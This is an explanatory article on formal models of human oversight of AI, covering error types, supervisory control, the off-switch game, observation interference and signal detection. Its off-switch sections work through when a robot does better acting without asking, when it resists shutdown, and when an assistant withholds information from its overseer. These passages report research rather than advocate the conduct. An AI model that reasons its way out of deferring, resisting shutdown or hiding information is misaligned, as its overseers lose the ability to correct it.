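# Formal models of human oversight of AI systems and how they treat human error

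## What a model of human oversight contains

In human oversight of an AI system, a person monitors the system and has the power to correct or stop it, in order to reduce harm. The overseer is the person who monitors, reviews or judges, such as a radiologist who checks an AI tool's reading of a brain scan or an engineer who approves or refuses a software agent's proposed actions. The European Union's AI Act requires oversight for high-risk AI systems. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar, describes oversight as the last layer of risk mitigation and as heavily dependent on the other safeguards.

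Researchers build models of oversight to work out how much harm it prevents. A model is formal if it defines the possible situations, the actions open to the AI and the overseer, and the rules that connect them precisely enough that conclusions follow by proof or computation. It is quantitative if it includes numbers for things like how often the AI proposes something dangerous, how often the person notices, and how long an answer takes. A formal model need not be quantitative. For example, it can be used to prove that no sequence of events lets an agent delete a file without approval, without using probabilities. A quantitative model may also have little theory behind it, as when someone estimates from records how many errors reviewers catch at different workloads.

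Both kinds of modeller have to decide what oversight is for. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework from the same seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. They describe oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims at "sufficiently mitigating risks" in the use of an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Because the activity is deliberate, an organisation has to assign it, so a colleague who happens to notice a fault is not an overseer. In this framework, oversight is effective if it makes harms less likely and less severe.

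That test allows for more and less demanding goals, and Gaube and colleagues name three. In handover, the person only needs to take over when the AI fails or reaches the edge of its competence. In error detection, the person has to find inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it. The most demanding goal is synergy, which at its fullest means that person and AI together do better than either alone. The choice of goal changes how a model rates an overseer. Someone who refuses every request catches every dangerous one, and so scores very well if only caught errors count, but is useless if the goal is synergy. The word "sufficiently" also involves a choice, since Langer and colleagues point out that any threshold for sufficient oversight needs a normative judgement. A model can therefore estimate the remaining risk but can't settle whether people should accept it.

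### From the AI's action to its effect

In the Dagstuhl framework, oversight is a control loop in which overseers monitor, assess risk, decide, intervene, and then monitor the effects of their intervention. The loop runs in several layers. A reviewer may correct single outputs in real time, a developer may watch for slow drift over weeks, and a compliance officer may enforce regulations and contracts. Errors are easier to locate if we consider only the real-time layer and divide the loop slightly differently, into five steps.

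Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision, is working on a company's server. Its instructions tell it to ask an engineer before it deletes files. The disk fills up, and the agent asks to remove a folder named "old exports". The engineer should refuse, because the folder holds the only copy of last year's invoices.

The first step is the AI's action, here a request. Escalation means passing an AI action or output to a person for a decision. The earliest failure is that no escalation happens. Suppose the agent had emptied the folder by overwriting the files, which its instructions did not count as deletion. The engineer would not have been asked to decide, and so could not have decided wrongly. Any human error would have been made weeks earlier, by whoever wrote the instructions.

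Next, evidence has to reach the overseer. The engineer sees a folder name, a size and the agent's stated reason, but not the invoices. Gaube and colleagues write that monitoring suffers when relevant cues are "hidden, delayed, or fragmented across systems". Here, the relevant cue is that there is no backup, and that information is in another tool. If it never appears on her screen, she can reason correctly and still approve the action.

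She then judges the request. Gaube and colleagues treat this step as signal detection, in which the overseer notices cues, interprets them, and accumulates evidence until she has enough to justify stepping in. Accepting the dangerous request is a miss, while refusing it would have been a false alarm if the folder had been junk. Her detection rate is the share of dangerous requests that she catches. She can fail to notice the folder name because this is the fortieth request of the day and she no longer reads them, or she can notice the name and misread it because "old exports" always meant rubbish in her last job.

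An overseer who judges correctly still has to act on that judgement. She might refuse, edit the command, ask the agent a question or halt it. She may press the wrong button, lack permission to halt an agent that another team runs, or assume that a second reviewer will deal with the problem. Gaube and colleagues found this last risk when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, where neither might feel responsible. Her response can also do damage, for example if she halts the agent halfway through an unrelated job and corrupts a database.

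Finally, the response takes effect, in time or too late. Suppose the agent waits sixty seconds for an answer and then goes ahead, and the engineer refuses after ninety. She judged and responded correctly, but the agent has already deleted the invoices. With a backup, restoring them would have taken an hour's work. So a modeller needs to know how long the response takes, how soon the harm occurs, and whether anyone can undo the harm.

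Friction is anything that delays or weakens the effect of a correct judgement, such as waiting, unclear authority or a poor interface. It is easily mistaken for human error in an accident report, because a person was the last to touch the controls. The difference matters to a modeller because training the engineer better would not change a sixty-second timeout.

### Kinds of human error

Errors of judgement can be random or systematic. A random error varies by chance from one judgement to the next. If the engineer saw the same request on ten different days, she might approve it once, on the day she slept badly. A systematic error recurs on the same kind of case. If she wrongly believes that the company backs up every folder at night, she will approve the request on all ten days.

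This difference determines how much a second review helps. Asking again, or asking someone else, removes much of the random error, since two people seldom have a lapse on the same request. It does nothing about a false belief that the engineer still holds, and very little if her colleague learnt the same belief in the same induction course. A model that specifies only that reviewers are wrong one time in ten doesn't distinguish random errors from false beliefs, which can lead to very different accidents even at the same error rate.

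Psychologists also distinguish errors in carrying out a plan from errors in the plan itself. The most widely used definitions come from James Reason's 1990 work, which the medical course *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* reproduces. Slips and lapses are failures to carry out or remember a sequence of actions, whether or not the plan was sound. Mistakes are failures of judgement, in which the person does what she intended but the intention was wrong. If the engineer decides to refuse a request but hits the key for "approve", she has made a slip. If she means to come back to the request after a meeting and forgets, that is a lapse. If she approves it because she wrongly believes there is a backup, that is a mistake.

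Slips and mistakes need mostly different remedies. An "are you sure?" prompt may catch a slip, because it gives the overseer a moment to notice that her action doesn't match her intention, but it will not catch a mistake, because she intended the action and is sure it is right.

Slips and mistakes can each be random or systematic, so a modeller has to classify an error on both distinctions. If the "approve" button sits where another popular tool puts "refuse", many people in an office will slip in the same direction, week after week. A person can also reach a wrong conclusion on Tuesday that she would not have reached on Monday, which makes the mistake random.

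Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, add a category besides slips and mistakes, for situations that demand more time, knowledge, processing capacity or precision than the operator has. For example, nobody can read four hundred requests an hour, so counting the unread ones as lapses of attention would wrongly blame the operator for a problem caused by the number of requests.

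### The ideal overseer and what lies outside the model

Many modellers leave all of this out and assume an ideal overseer, a person who is always available, attentive and right. In the example, availability removes the queue and the meeting, attention removes the forgotten request, and being right removes the mistake about backups. The assumption doesn't address the agent that never asked or the timeout.

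How the model treats missing evidence depends on which of two things "always right" means. If it means that the overseer draws the correct conclusion from what is on her screen, she approves, because nothing on the screen mentions backups. If it means that her verdict always fits the facts, she refuses, and the modeller has assumed perfect evidence as well as perfect judgement, possibly without meaning to.

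Assuming a flawless reviewer is useful for testing whether a badly written escalation rule would cause oversight to fail even if the reviewer made no mistakes. The result is roughly an upper limit on what oversight could achieve under that rule. It becomes misleading when a reader treats it as a prediction of what oversight will achieve.

Dropping the ideal overseer makes a model more realistic, but only about the situations its author thought of. Unplanned conditions are situations missing from the model's list of states and events. For example, a model might assume that a folder is either needed or not needed and that the engineer either approves or refuses. That model cannot represent a folder that is really a link to another department's drive, or an agent that deletes the key to some encrypted files but leaves the files untouched. Friction can be included as a delay or a chance of failure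 once somebody has thought of it, but an unplanned condition is assigned no value at all. This is a problem because people want a human overseer largely to cope with surprises. Sheridan and Hennessy count backing up automatic systems in unanticipated situations among the principal roles of people, and note that decision errors are also most likely in these situations.

### Supervisory control, its ironies and the four conditions

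Engineers met most of these problems long before coding agents existed. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied people who work through machines at a distance. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and considered models of what they called human supervisory control, in which a computer runs the process from moment to moment while a person sets the starting conditions, watches, and adjusts now and then. The name comes from the office, where a supervisor gives general directions and staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary.

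Sheridan and Hennessy, reporting on a two-day workshop of nine experts, divide the supervisor's work into planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary and learning from the experience. The coding agent's five steps show the monitoring and intervening in more detail. Planning and instructing happened earlier, when somebody wrote the rule about deletions, and learning happens, if at all, after the invoices have been deleted.

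The workshop's participants also asked how closely a formal model of the supervisor could meet the standards of control theory. That theory needs equations that link a process's outputs to its inputs and expected disturbances, an explicit measure of good performance, and a specification of the equipment and people available. The participants thought human supervision met none of these requirements well, because nobody fully understands the real process, there are usually as many vague measures of good performance as there are people, and people are limited in speed, power and precision. After a decade of modelling, Sheridan and Hennessy called the results "not very promising". Existing models described single functions such as monitoring or planning, and none had served for more than one of three tasks: starting and stopping a plant, tuning it, and managing its faults. Sheridan did not think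 it was right to wait for a unified model. In a later short statement in *Automation*, Sheridan compares modelling the supervisor to modelling "management" and expects many models for the separate functions. The field is still roughly divided this way, with different families of models for choices, detection and waiting.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised a more basic worry about the supervisor's job in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which looked mainly at process plants such as chemical works. She argued that designers regard operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can, leaving operators with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate. One of these tasks is monitoring the automatic system, but even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for long when almost nothing happens. Making operators write a log doesn't solve this, since people can write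 down numbers without noticing what they are, and clicking "approve" is presumably no better. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

The other task left to the operator is taking over in an emergency. Manual skills and rarely used knowledge both fade. Operators also need time to work out what the plant is doing, which is why those who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. Someone who takes over at once must act on minimal information when the process is behaving abnormally and requires more skill than usual. Rehearsal and written procedures have limits, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault or write a procedure for every possibility. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the largest investment in operator training.

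Bainbridge's sharpest argument is that the plant's owners installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, yet they ask the operator to confirm that it decides well. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. This applies only partly to the coding agent. Her operator had to keep up with a computer in real time, whereas a deletion request can wait for an answer, and the engineer may know things about the company that the agent doesn't. The difficulty remains when the agent's work is too fast or too intricate for its reviewer to follow. Her argument also counts directly against the assumption of an ideal overseer, because she gives reasons why a person in this job will sometimes be inattentive and sometimes be wrong.

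If the ideal is out of reach, what would a good enough overseer need? Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, answer with four conditions, and hold that a person oversees effectively if and only if all four are met:

- Causal power: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A dead stop button gives only a "pseudo-option".
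- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- Self-control: the person can decide on an action and carry it through. Severe lack of sleep undermines this, and so does a job so dull that any normal mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard to everyone else's interests.

The engineer's troubles fit fairly easily under these headings. The missing backup information and her false belief about nightly copies are both gaps in epistemic access. Her slip looks like a failure of self-control, since she decided one thing and did another. The timeout took away her causal power. Fitting intentions cover a case that purely cognitive accounts of error overlook. Sterz and colleagues describe overseers who see the problem with an output but let it stand because overriding it would mean filing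 a report that they could not easily justify.

None of the conditions requires perfection. Overseers may be unsure or even ignorant about parts of their situation, provided they know enough to do the job, so assuming an ideal overseer assumes much more than effective oversight requires. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge and power is enough, because the amounts differ between, for example, a factory robot and a university admissions tool. A quantitative model needs specific values, such as how likely the engineer is to stop at the words "old exports" and how many seconds pass before her refusal reaches the disk.

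## Random error in the overseer's choices

The simplest model of human error gives the overseer one decision, whether to allow or stop an action, and some chance of deciding wrongly. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analysed a small game built around that decision to study when an AI system has a reason to leave its off switch working.

### The off-switch game

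A robot is deciding whether to take an action worth U to a person, where U may be negative. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's goal is to get as much value for the person as possible. It moves first and has three options. It can act without asking, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also defer, announcing the action and waiting for the person to allow it (yielding U) or stop it (yielding 0). "Robot" here covers any AI system with these options, including a coding agent deciding whether to delete a folder.

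Suppose the person is perfectly rational, so she allows the action whenever U is positive and stops it whenever U is negative. If the action is good, deferring yields as much as acting and more than switching off. If the action is bad, deferring yields as much as switching off and more than acting. Deferring therefore never does worse than either alternative, and it does strictly better on average if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

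Let G be the expected gain from good actions, which is the probability that U is positive times its average value when positive. Let L be the expected loss from bad actions, which is the probability that U is negative times its average absolute value when negative. Acting is worth G − L, switching off is worth 0, and deferring is worth G. The advantage of deferring over the next best option is therefore the smaller of G and L.

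The robot gains by deferring to the overseer only because her decision depends on U, the value of the robot's action. If lightning triggered the off switch at random, the robot would get some fraction of the action's expected value, which can't exceed what it would get from the better of acting and switching itself off. The robot also has to be unsure of U. If it already knows U, it learns nothing by asking, and any chance that the overseer errs makes asking a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The right action is clear and the toddler would use an off switch badly, so the car should not offer one.

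### A constant chance of error

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs et al., 2017) calls a person p-rational if she picks the better option with probability p and the worse one otherwise. She therefore allows a good action with probability p and a bad one with probability 1 − p. Deferring to her is worth pG − (1 − p)L, where G is the gain if the action is good and L is the loss if it is bad, each weighted by the probability of that case.

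Deferring beats switching off, which is worth 0, when pG > (1 − p)L, or p/(1 − p) > L/G. It beats acting when pG − (1 − p)L > G − L, which simplifies to pL > (1 − p)G, or p/(1 − p) > G/L. So deferring beats both when p/(1 − p) exceeds the larger of G/L and L/G. One of those ratios is always at least 1, so the person has to be right more than half the time. If G equals L, that is enough.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. Then G is 9 and L is 1, so deferring is better than acting only if p/(1 − p) exceeds 9, which means p must exceed 0.9. At p = 0.95, deferring is worth 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 1 = 8.5, while acting is worth 8. At p = 0.85, deferring is worth only 7.5, so the robot does better by acting without her.

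The overseer is not worth asking, even though she is right 85% of the time. Most actions are good, so even if she said "stop", the chance that the action is good would still be about 61%. Her verdict would therefore never change what the robot ought to do, given its beliefs.

An unreliable overseer doesn't always lead the robot to act without asking, though. If the action is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1, then G is 0.9 and L is 10. Acting now has an expected value of −9.1, so the robot's better alternative to asking is to switch itself off, which it does unless p is above roughly 0.92. Human error in this case prevents some useful work but doesn't cause a disaster.

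Wängberg and colleagues also allow the probability of a right choice to differ between good and bad actions, which separates false alarms from misses. This distinction matters for real oversight because an overseer's overall accuracy doesn't determine whether deferring to her is better than acting without her. In the ±10 example, 90% of the actions are good, so an engineer who approves everything without reading it is right 90% of the time. Deferring to her is worth exactly as much as acting without her, since she never stops anything. In general, deferring beats acting only if the losses prevented by stopping bad actions outweigh the gains lost by refusing good ones.

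### Errors that become rarer as the stakes rise

With a constant p, the engineer is as likely to approve the loss of last year's invoices as the loss of a junk file. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a different rule, on which a person mostly errs when little depends on the choice. Researchers call it Boltzmann rationality. If the two options differ in value by d, the chance of choosing the worse one is 1/(1 + e^(βd)), where β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person is tossing a coin, and as β grows she approaches perfection. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues divide by β where most later papers multiply by it, so in their notation 0 means perfectly rational.)

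With β = 0.5, she errs about 38% of the time when the choice is worth 1 and about 0.7% of the time when it is worth 10. The table compares her with someone whose p is always 0.95. In both rows, the action is good with probability 0.9.

| Value of the action | Acting | Error rate, constant p | Deferring, constant p | Error rate, Boltzmann | Deferring, Boltzmann |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1 | 0.8 | 5% | 0.85 | 38% | 0.52 |
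| +10 or −10 | 8 | 5% | 8.5 | 0.7% | 8.9 |

When p is constant, only the ratio of G to L matters, so multiplying every value by ten changes the robot's choice only under the Boltzmann rule. Under that rule, the robot should ask about the high-stakes action and go ahead with the low-stakes one, switching when the possible gain and loss are both about 4.4. This is reassuring for oversight because the person is most reliable when the stakes are highest. But the pattern comes from the choice of formula, and a modeller who wants to rely on it needs evidence that real overseers behave this way.

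Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also worked out a more general case, in which the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of deferring over the next best option is then σ²S − |μ|C. C is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess, and S is the average rate at which her chance of allowing the action rises as U rises, a rough measure of how well her choices track its value. The term |μ|C is what the robot would lose by deferring if her corrections were unrelated to U, and σ²S is what it gains because her choices depend on U. So the robot should defer when it is very unsure about U, when μ is close to zero, or when her choices respond sharply to U.

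Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence supported. More uncertainty than that made it defer more but also made it less useful, and the loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Errors that fit neither rule

Neither rule fits the engineer's false belief about nightly backups. The stakes are high, so the Boltzmann rule makes it very unlikely that she approves the deletion, but she is responding to the stakes as she sees them, and she sees a junk folder. A constant p does no better. She may be right on 95% of all requests and still wrong on every request of this kind, and a robot that relies on the 95% will ask her about exactly the cases where her answer is worthless. (Errors that recur on the same questions are also a problem for human judges in debates between AI systems,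 and errors that several reviewers share weaken the case for a second check.)

Emergencies can reverse the Boltzmann pattern. When an operator has to take over suddenly, as in Bainbridge's plants, the error rate may well rise with the stakes. Neither rule accounts for time or workload, so both treat the fortieth request of the day the same as the first.

Boltzmann rationality has a subtler problem as a model of human limits. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a perfectly Boltzmann person would have to estimate the value of every option perfectly, because the odds of each error depend on the exact values. She knows everything relevant and then chooses with a bit of noise. The model therefore omits the overseer who doesn't understand the options, which is probably the more common case when they come from an AI system that works faster than she can follow.

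Some human errors fit these models. Hitting the wrong key is plausibly about as likely for a big decision as for a small one, so a constant error probability p suits it, at least if the button layout doesn't favour one answer. The Boltzmann formula comes close to describing an overseer who hesitates between two nearly equal options and picks the slightly worse one.

### Later versions of the game

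In the original game, the robot starts with a belief about what the person wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) has the robot learn this from a message she sends first. The message lists her choices between pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. From these choices the robot estimates how much she values each option and how uncertain that estimate is. It can then replace the status quo with a new option, do nothing or let her decide.

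The person in this model is boundedly rational, meaning she reasons sensibly within limited abilities. In the main version, she compares the options after adding random noise to the value of each. The results match the 2016 results. If she makes no errors, the robot never loses by deferring. If she makes errors, deferring is never optimal for a robot that has no uncertainty about her values. If she makes errors and the robot is uncertain, whether deferring is optimal depends on how large her errors and its uncertainty are.

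Benavoli and colleagues also model a person who makes no random errors but can't distinguish two options whose values differ by less than a certain amount. For a robot that is certain of her values, deferring is then worse than acting on its own only when the options are that close. When they add a penalty for communication, a robot that is certain of the person's values never asks, even if she is perfectly rational, because it would incur the penalty and learn nothing.

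Benavoli and colleagues then ran 1,000 simulations, each with a message of 30 noisy choices, and compared four ways of estimating the person's values. The robot never deferred when it kept only a single best estimate, which is what an ordinary neural network would give it. It sometimes deferred with each of the three methods that tracked uncertainty, and the differences among those three were fairly small. They conclude that developers should not build AI systems on methods that ignore uncertainty. The simulation illustrates their theorem but doesn't test it independently, because a robot with a single estimate could not have deferred under their rules. They admit that the robot and the person start from the same prior beliefs in their game, which is unlikely in practice.

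They also object to the p-rational model because it treats a person who errs as trying to minimise her own utility. With only two options this is harmless, because any error means choosing the worse one. It would matter if she could also edit the action or ask a question, because the model would then have her pick the most damaging response whenever she erred. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) nevertheless goes back to a fixed probability that the person acts rationally, which makes the game easier to fit into a larger theory of interacting agents.

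All these versions calculate what the robot should do from its beliefs about the person, which may be wrong. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Carey for the point that a robot with a mistaken prior about the person's rationality or values can resist correction even within the framework meant to prevent it. In the ±10 example, a robot that puts her reliability at 0.85 goes ahead without her even if the true figure is 0.99.

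The original paper notes another weakness in its model, which assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot has other sources, it may do better by disabling the switch, finding out what it needs to know, and then deciding. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a version by Garber and colleagues in which private information can lead a robot to resist shutdown even when it shares the person's goals.

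### Withholding information from an error-prone person

An AI system that knows its overseer makes errors can also change what she sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) study an assistant that has exactly the same goals as the person it serves. They find that even this assistant should sometimes interfere with her observations, which they define as giving her less information than an otherwise equivalent action would have given.

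In one example, a person must run a command with one of two settings. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which tells her which setting is better but not by how much. With the summary, she treats the better setting as worth 4, the average of 1 and 7.

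Suppose she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. With the summary, she errs 1.8% of the time, and her choice is worth about 3.93 on average. With the manual, she almost never errs when the better setting is worth 7, but she errs 27% of the time when it is worth 1. Her choice is then worth about 3.86 on average, so the assistant serves her slightly better by withholding the manual. Emmons and colleagues prove that for every value of β there is some game in which the best assistant for such a person withholds information.

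Their informal explanation is that a long manual is easier to misread, but the calculation doesn't include length or reading. The summary is worth more because it leaves out the cases where the choice hardly matters, in which she would have been careless. If we give her a constant p instead, the manual and the summary are both worth 4p and there is no reason to withhold anything. If we keep the Boltzmann rule but divide all the values by ten, the manual is worth more, at about 0.26 compared with 0.24 for the summary. The general result proves only that this incentive can exist. How often an assistant would face it in practice depends on how people err.

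Emmons and colleagues ran a simulation in which an assistant could hide some of five products from a simulated, Boltzmann-rational shopper. Each had information the other lacked, and the assistant's concerned two of the products. When the shopper's choices were close to random, it was best to hide four of the five, which amounts to choosing for her. As she became more rational, hiding products did more harm, because it kept her from using what she knew.

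Emmons and colleagues found two other reasons for an assistant to interfere with what a person sees: to pass on something it knows, for instance by leaving incompatible versions out of a list of software, and to find out what the person prefers. Neither reason applies if the assistant and the person can communicate freely. Human error gives the assistant a reason to interfere even when neither side has private information. This is a problem for oversight because an overseer who sees a shortened log can't easily tell whether the system shortened it for her benefit. Emmons and colleagues suggest that systems should disclose when they interfere and let the user override the interference.

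### Learning a person's goals from imperfect choices

An error model also matters when developers train an AI system on human choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, and developers use the comparisons to fit a reward function, a formula that scores how good an output is. They then train the system to score highly. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the Boltzmann rule as the standard model of how people make these comparisons, usually with one fixed β for everyone. If the rule is wrong, the developers will mistake some errors for preferences.

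Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that if we assume nothing about how people err, we can't infer what a person wants from her behaviour alone. They split a person into a reward function, which is what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

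Suppose the engineer approves the deletion of the invoices. She may want to keep them but believe there is a backup. She may be rational and care more about disk space. Or she may want to free up disk space but be bad at it, and have approved the right action by accident. With a suitable planner, each explanation fits everything she has ever done, so watching her for longer doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows exactly what she would do in every situation. Drawing on a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, they add that whatever an AI system does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

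Choosing the simplest explanation of the overseer's behavior doesn't tell us what she wants, if we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd: that she wants nothing and just happens to behave this way, that she wants to do exactly what she does, or that she hates everything she does and always picks the worst option. And if we take a sensible explanation and reverse both her goals and her planner (the process that turns goals into choices), the result is about equally simple but has her wanting the exact opposite.

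Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, and support this with informal arguments. Their proofs depend on a "reasonable" programming language, since somebody could design a language in which the right answer is the shortest. Still, people manage to guess each other's goals, so they must share assumptions about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and argue that no amount of observed behaviour can supply them.

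In practice, developers make assumptions about how people err, so they need to know how much damage a slightly wrong assumption does. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result applies to actions that vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of observed actions, the paper constructs a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close as you like to the assumed model in every situation, but whose true goals are very far from the inferred ones, with a squared error more than half of the largest possible. The construction is contrived, because it changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data.

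The encouraging result depends on a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the assumed goals vary, the log-probability of any given action must have a single peak and curve downwards away from it by at least some amount c. Intuitively, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make her switch to vanilla. If both the real person and the model meet this condition, the expected squared error in the inferred goals is at most 2/c times the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which measures how much their probabilities for the same actions differ. The average is taken over the situations that the person actually encounters. Halving this average divergence therefore halves the bound on the squared error.

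Hong and colleagues apply this to people who overestimate their control over events and to people who undervalue the future. In both cases the limit grows in proportion to the bias, but the multiplier can be very large. For people who overestimate their control, it contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight the person gives to the next step's rewards relative to this one's. At γ = 0.99 that factor is 10,000, so for long tasks the guarantee may permit almost any error.

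Their experimental results look better than this worst case. They recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the assumed model of the player from a near-perfect pilot towards the imitation, the error in the inferred goal fell steadily. The goal was a single number, the landing pad's position, so this is modest evidence about anything as complicated as human values. Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation task in which the log-concavity condition fails, and warn that relying on the guarantee there could lead to catastrophically bad results without the user knowing it.

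Using the Boltzmann rule by default can do harm when a person's errors are of another type. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that assuming the wrong type of error did far more harm than the errors themselves. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she can't see a better one further away. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the distant reward can't be much better, while an observer who knows she is short-sighted does not.

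More recent papers use weaker or more flexible assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers a person who is still working out what to do and assumes only that she has "no regret", meaning that on average her results eventually come close to those of the best fixed strategy. An observer can learn from this which action she prefers in each situation, but in general nothing about how she ranks the others. Assuming that she is Boltzmann-rational restores guarantees about the whole reward function, with an accuracy that depends on how often she visits each situation. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* keeps the Boltzmann rule but lets β vary, so that comparisons likely to reflect a bias count for less. Someone still has to decide which comparisons those are, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that the choices alone can't determine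 this.

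## The overseer as a detector of AI mistakes

The off-switch models take the overseer's chance of error as given. Wängberg and colleagues allowed her to be right more often about good actions than about bad ones, but didn't explain what determines either rate. In signal detection theory, both rates depend on how well she can tell a faulty output from a sound one and how much evidence she needs before she rejects an output. The theory is used in fields such as medical diagnosis, radar and alarm systems. It suits oversight because it distinguishes an overseer who can't see a problem from one who notices a hint of one but approves the output anyway.

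### Two distributions and a criterion

Suppose the engineer rates, on a single scale, how suspicious each of the coding agent's requests looks. Sound requests mostly look harmless and faulty ones look worse on average, but a few sound requests look odd and a few faulty ones look ordinary. In the basic version of the theory, the ratings for each group follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and the two distributions have the same spread. The engineer's sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The distributions coincide at d′ = 0, so she can only guess, and they barely overlap at d′ = 4.

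As long as the distributions of suspicion for faulty and sound requests overlap, the overseer will make errors. She has to choose a point on the scale, her criterion, and refuse every request that looks more suspicious than that. Refusing a faulty request is a hit, allowing one is a miss, and refusing a sound request is a false alarm. Raising the criterion reduces false alarms but increases misses, and only a higher d′, which means a greater separation between the two distributions, can reduce both.

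We can work out both quantities from her record. Let H be her hit rate, which is the detection rate, and F her false alarm rate. Let z be the function that turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here c is the criterion's distance from the midpoint between the two averages, and a positive c means she wants more evidence before she refuses. An engineer who catches 84% of faulty requests and refuses 16% of sound ones has d′ = 2 and c = 0.

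In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose this theory as a framework for human oversight. In their framework, the overseer's task is to detect errors in the AI's output, which include unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. They give examples of task, system and personal features that may affect sensitivity or response bias, their term for a person's tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive. In the engineer's case, showing the backup status on her screen would raise d′, because dangerous deletions would then look different from safe ones. Requiring her to justify every refusal in writing would probably raise her criterion and leave d′ unchanged.

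To apply the theory to unfairness, somebody first has to choose a standard of fairness. A hiring tool that shortlists equal shares of men and women may be fair by one standard and unfair by another that compares only equally qualified applicants. An overseer's objection to its shortlist would then count as a false alarm by the first standard and a hit by the second.

### Why a good overseer misses rare faults

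Let p be the share of outputs that are faulty, the base rate. For any impression x, the likelihood ratio is how much more often faulty outputs produce that impression than sound ones do. Multiplying it by p/(1 − p) gives the odds that this output is faulty. The overseer should refuse when those odds, times the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. So she should refuse when the likelihood ratio exceeds

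k = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)

where each cost is the difference in value between the right response and the wrong one. If we measure x from the average of the sound outputs, the best criterion is at d′/2 + ln(k)/d′.

The table shows the best criterion at three base rates for an engineer with d′ = 2, for whom a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. It also compares her errors with those of a colleague who approves everything without reading it.

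| Faulty outputs | Best criterion | Faulty outputs caught | Sound outputs refused | Errors per 1,000 outputs | Errors if she approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% | 159 | 500 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 46% | 1.8% | 70 | 100 |
| 1% | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% | 9.5 | 10 |

The overseer distinguishes faulty outputs from sound ones equally well in all three cases, and she does as well as anyone with her ability could. When only one output in a hundred is faulty, an output that looks fairly suspicious is still much more likely to be sound, so she is right to let it pass. If she kept the criterion that worked when half the outputs were faulty, she would catch about eight of the ten faulty outputs in every thousand but reject about 157 sound ones.

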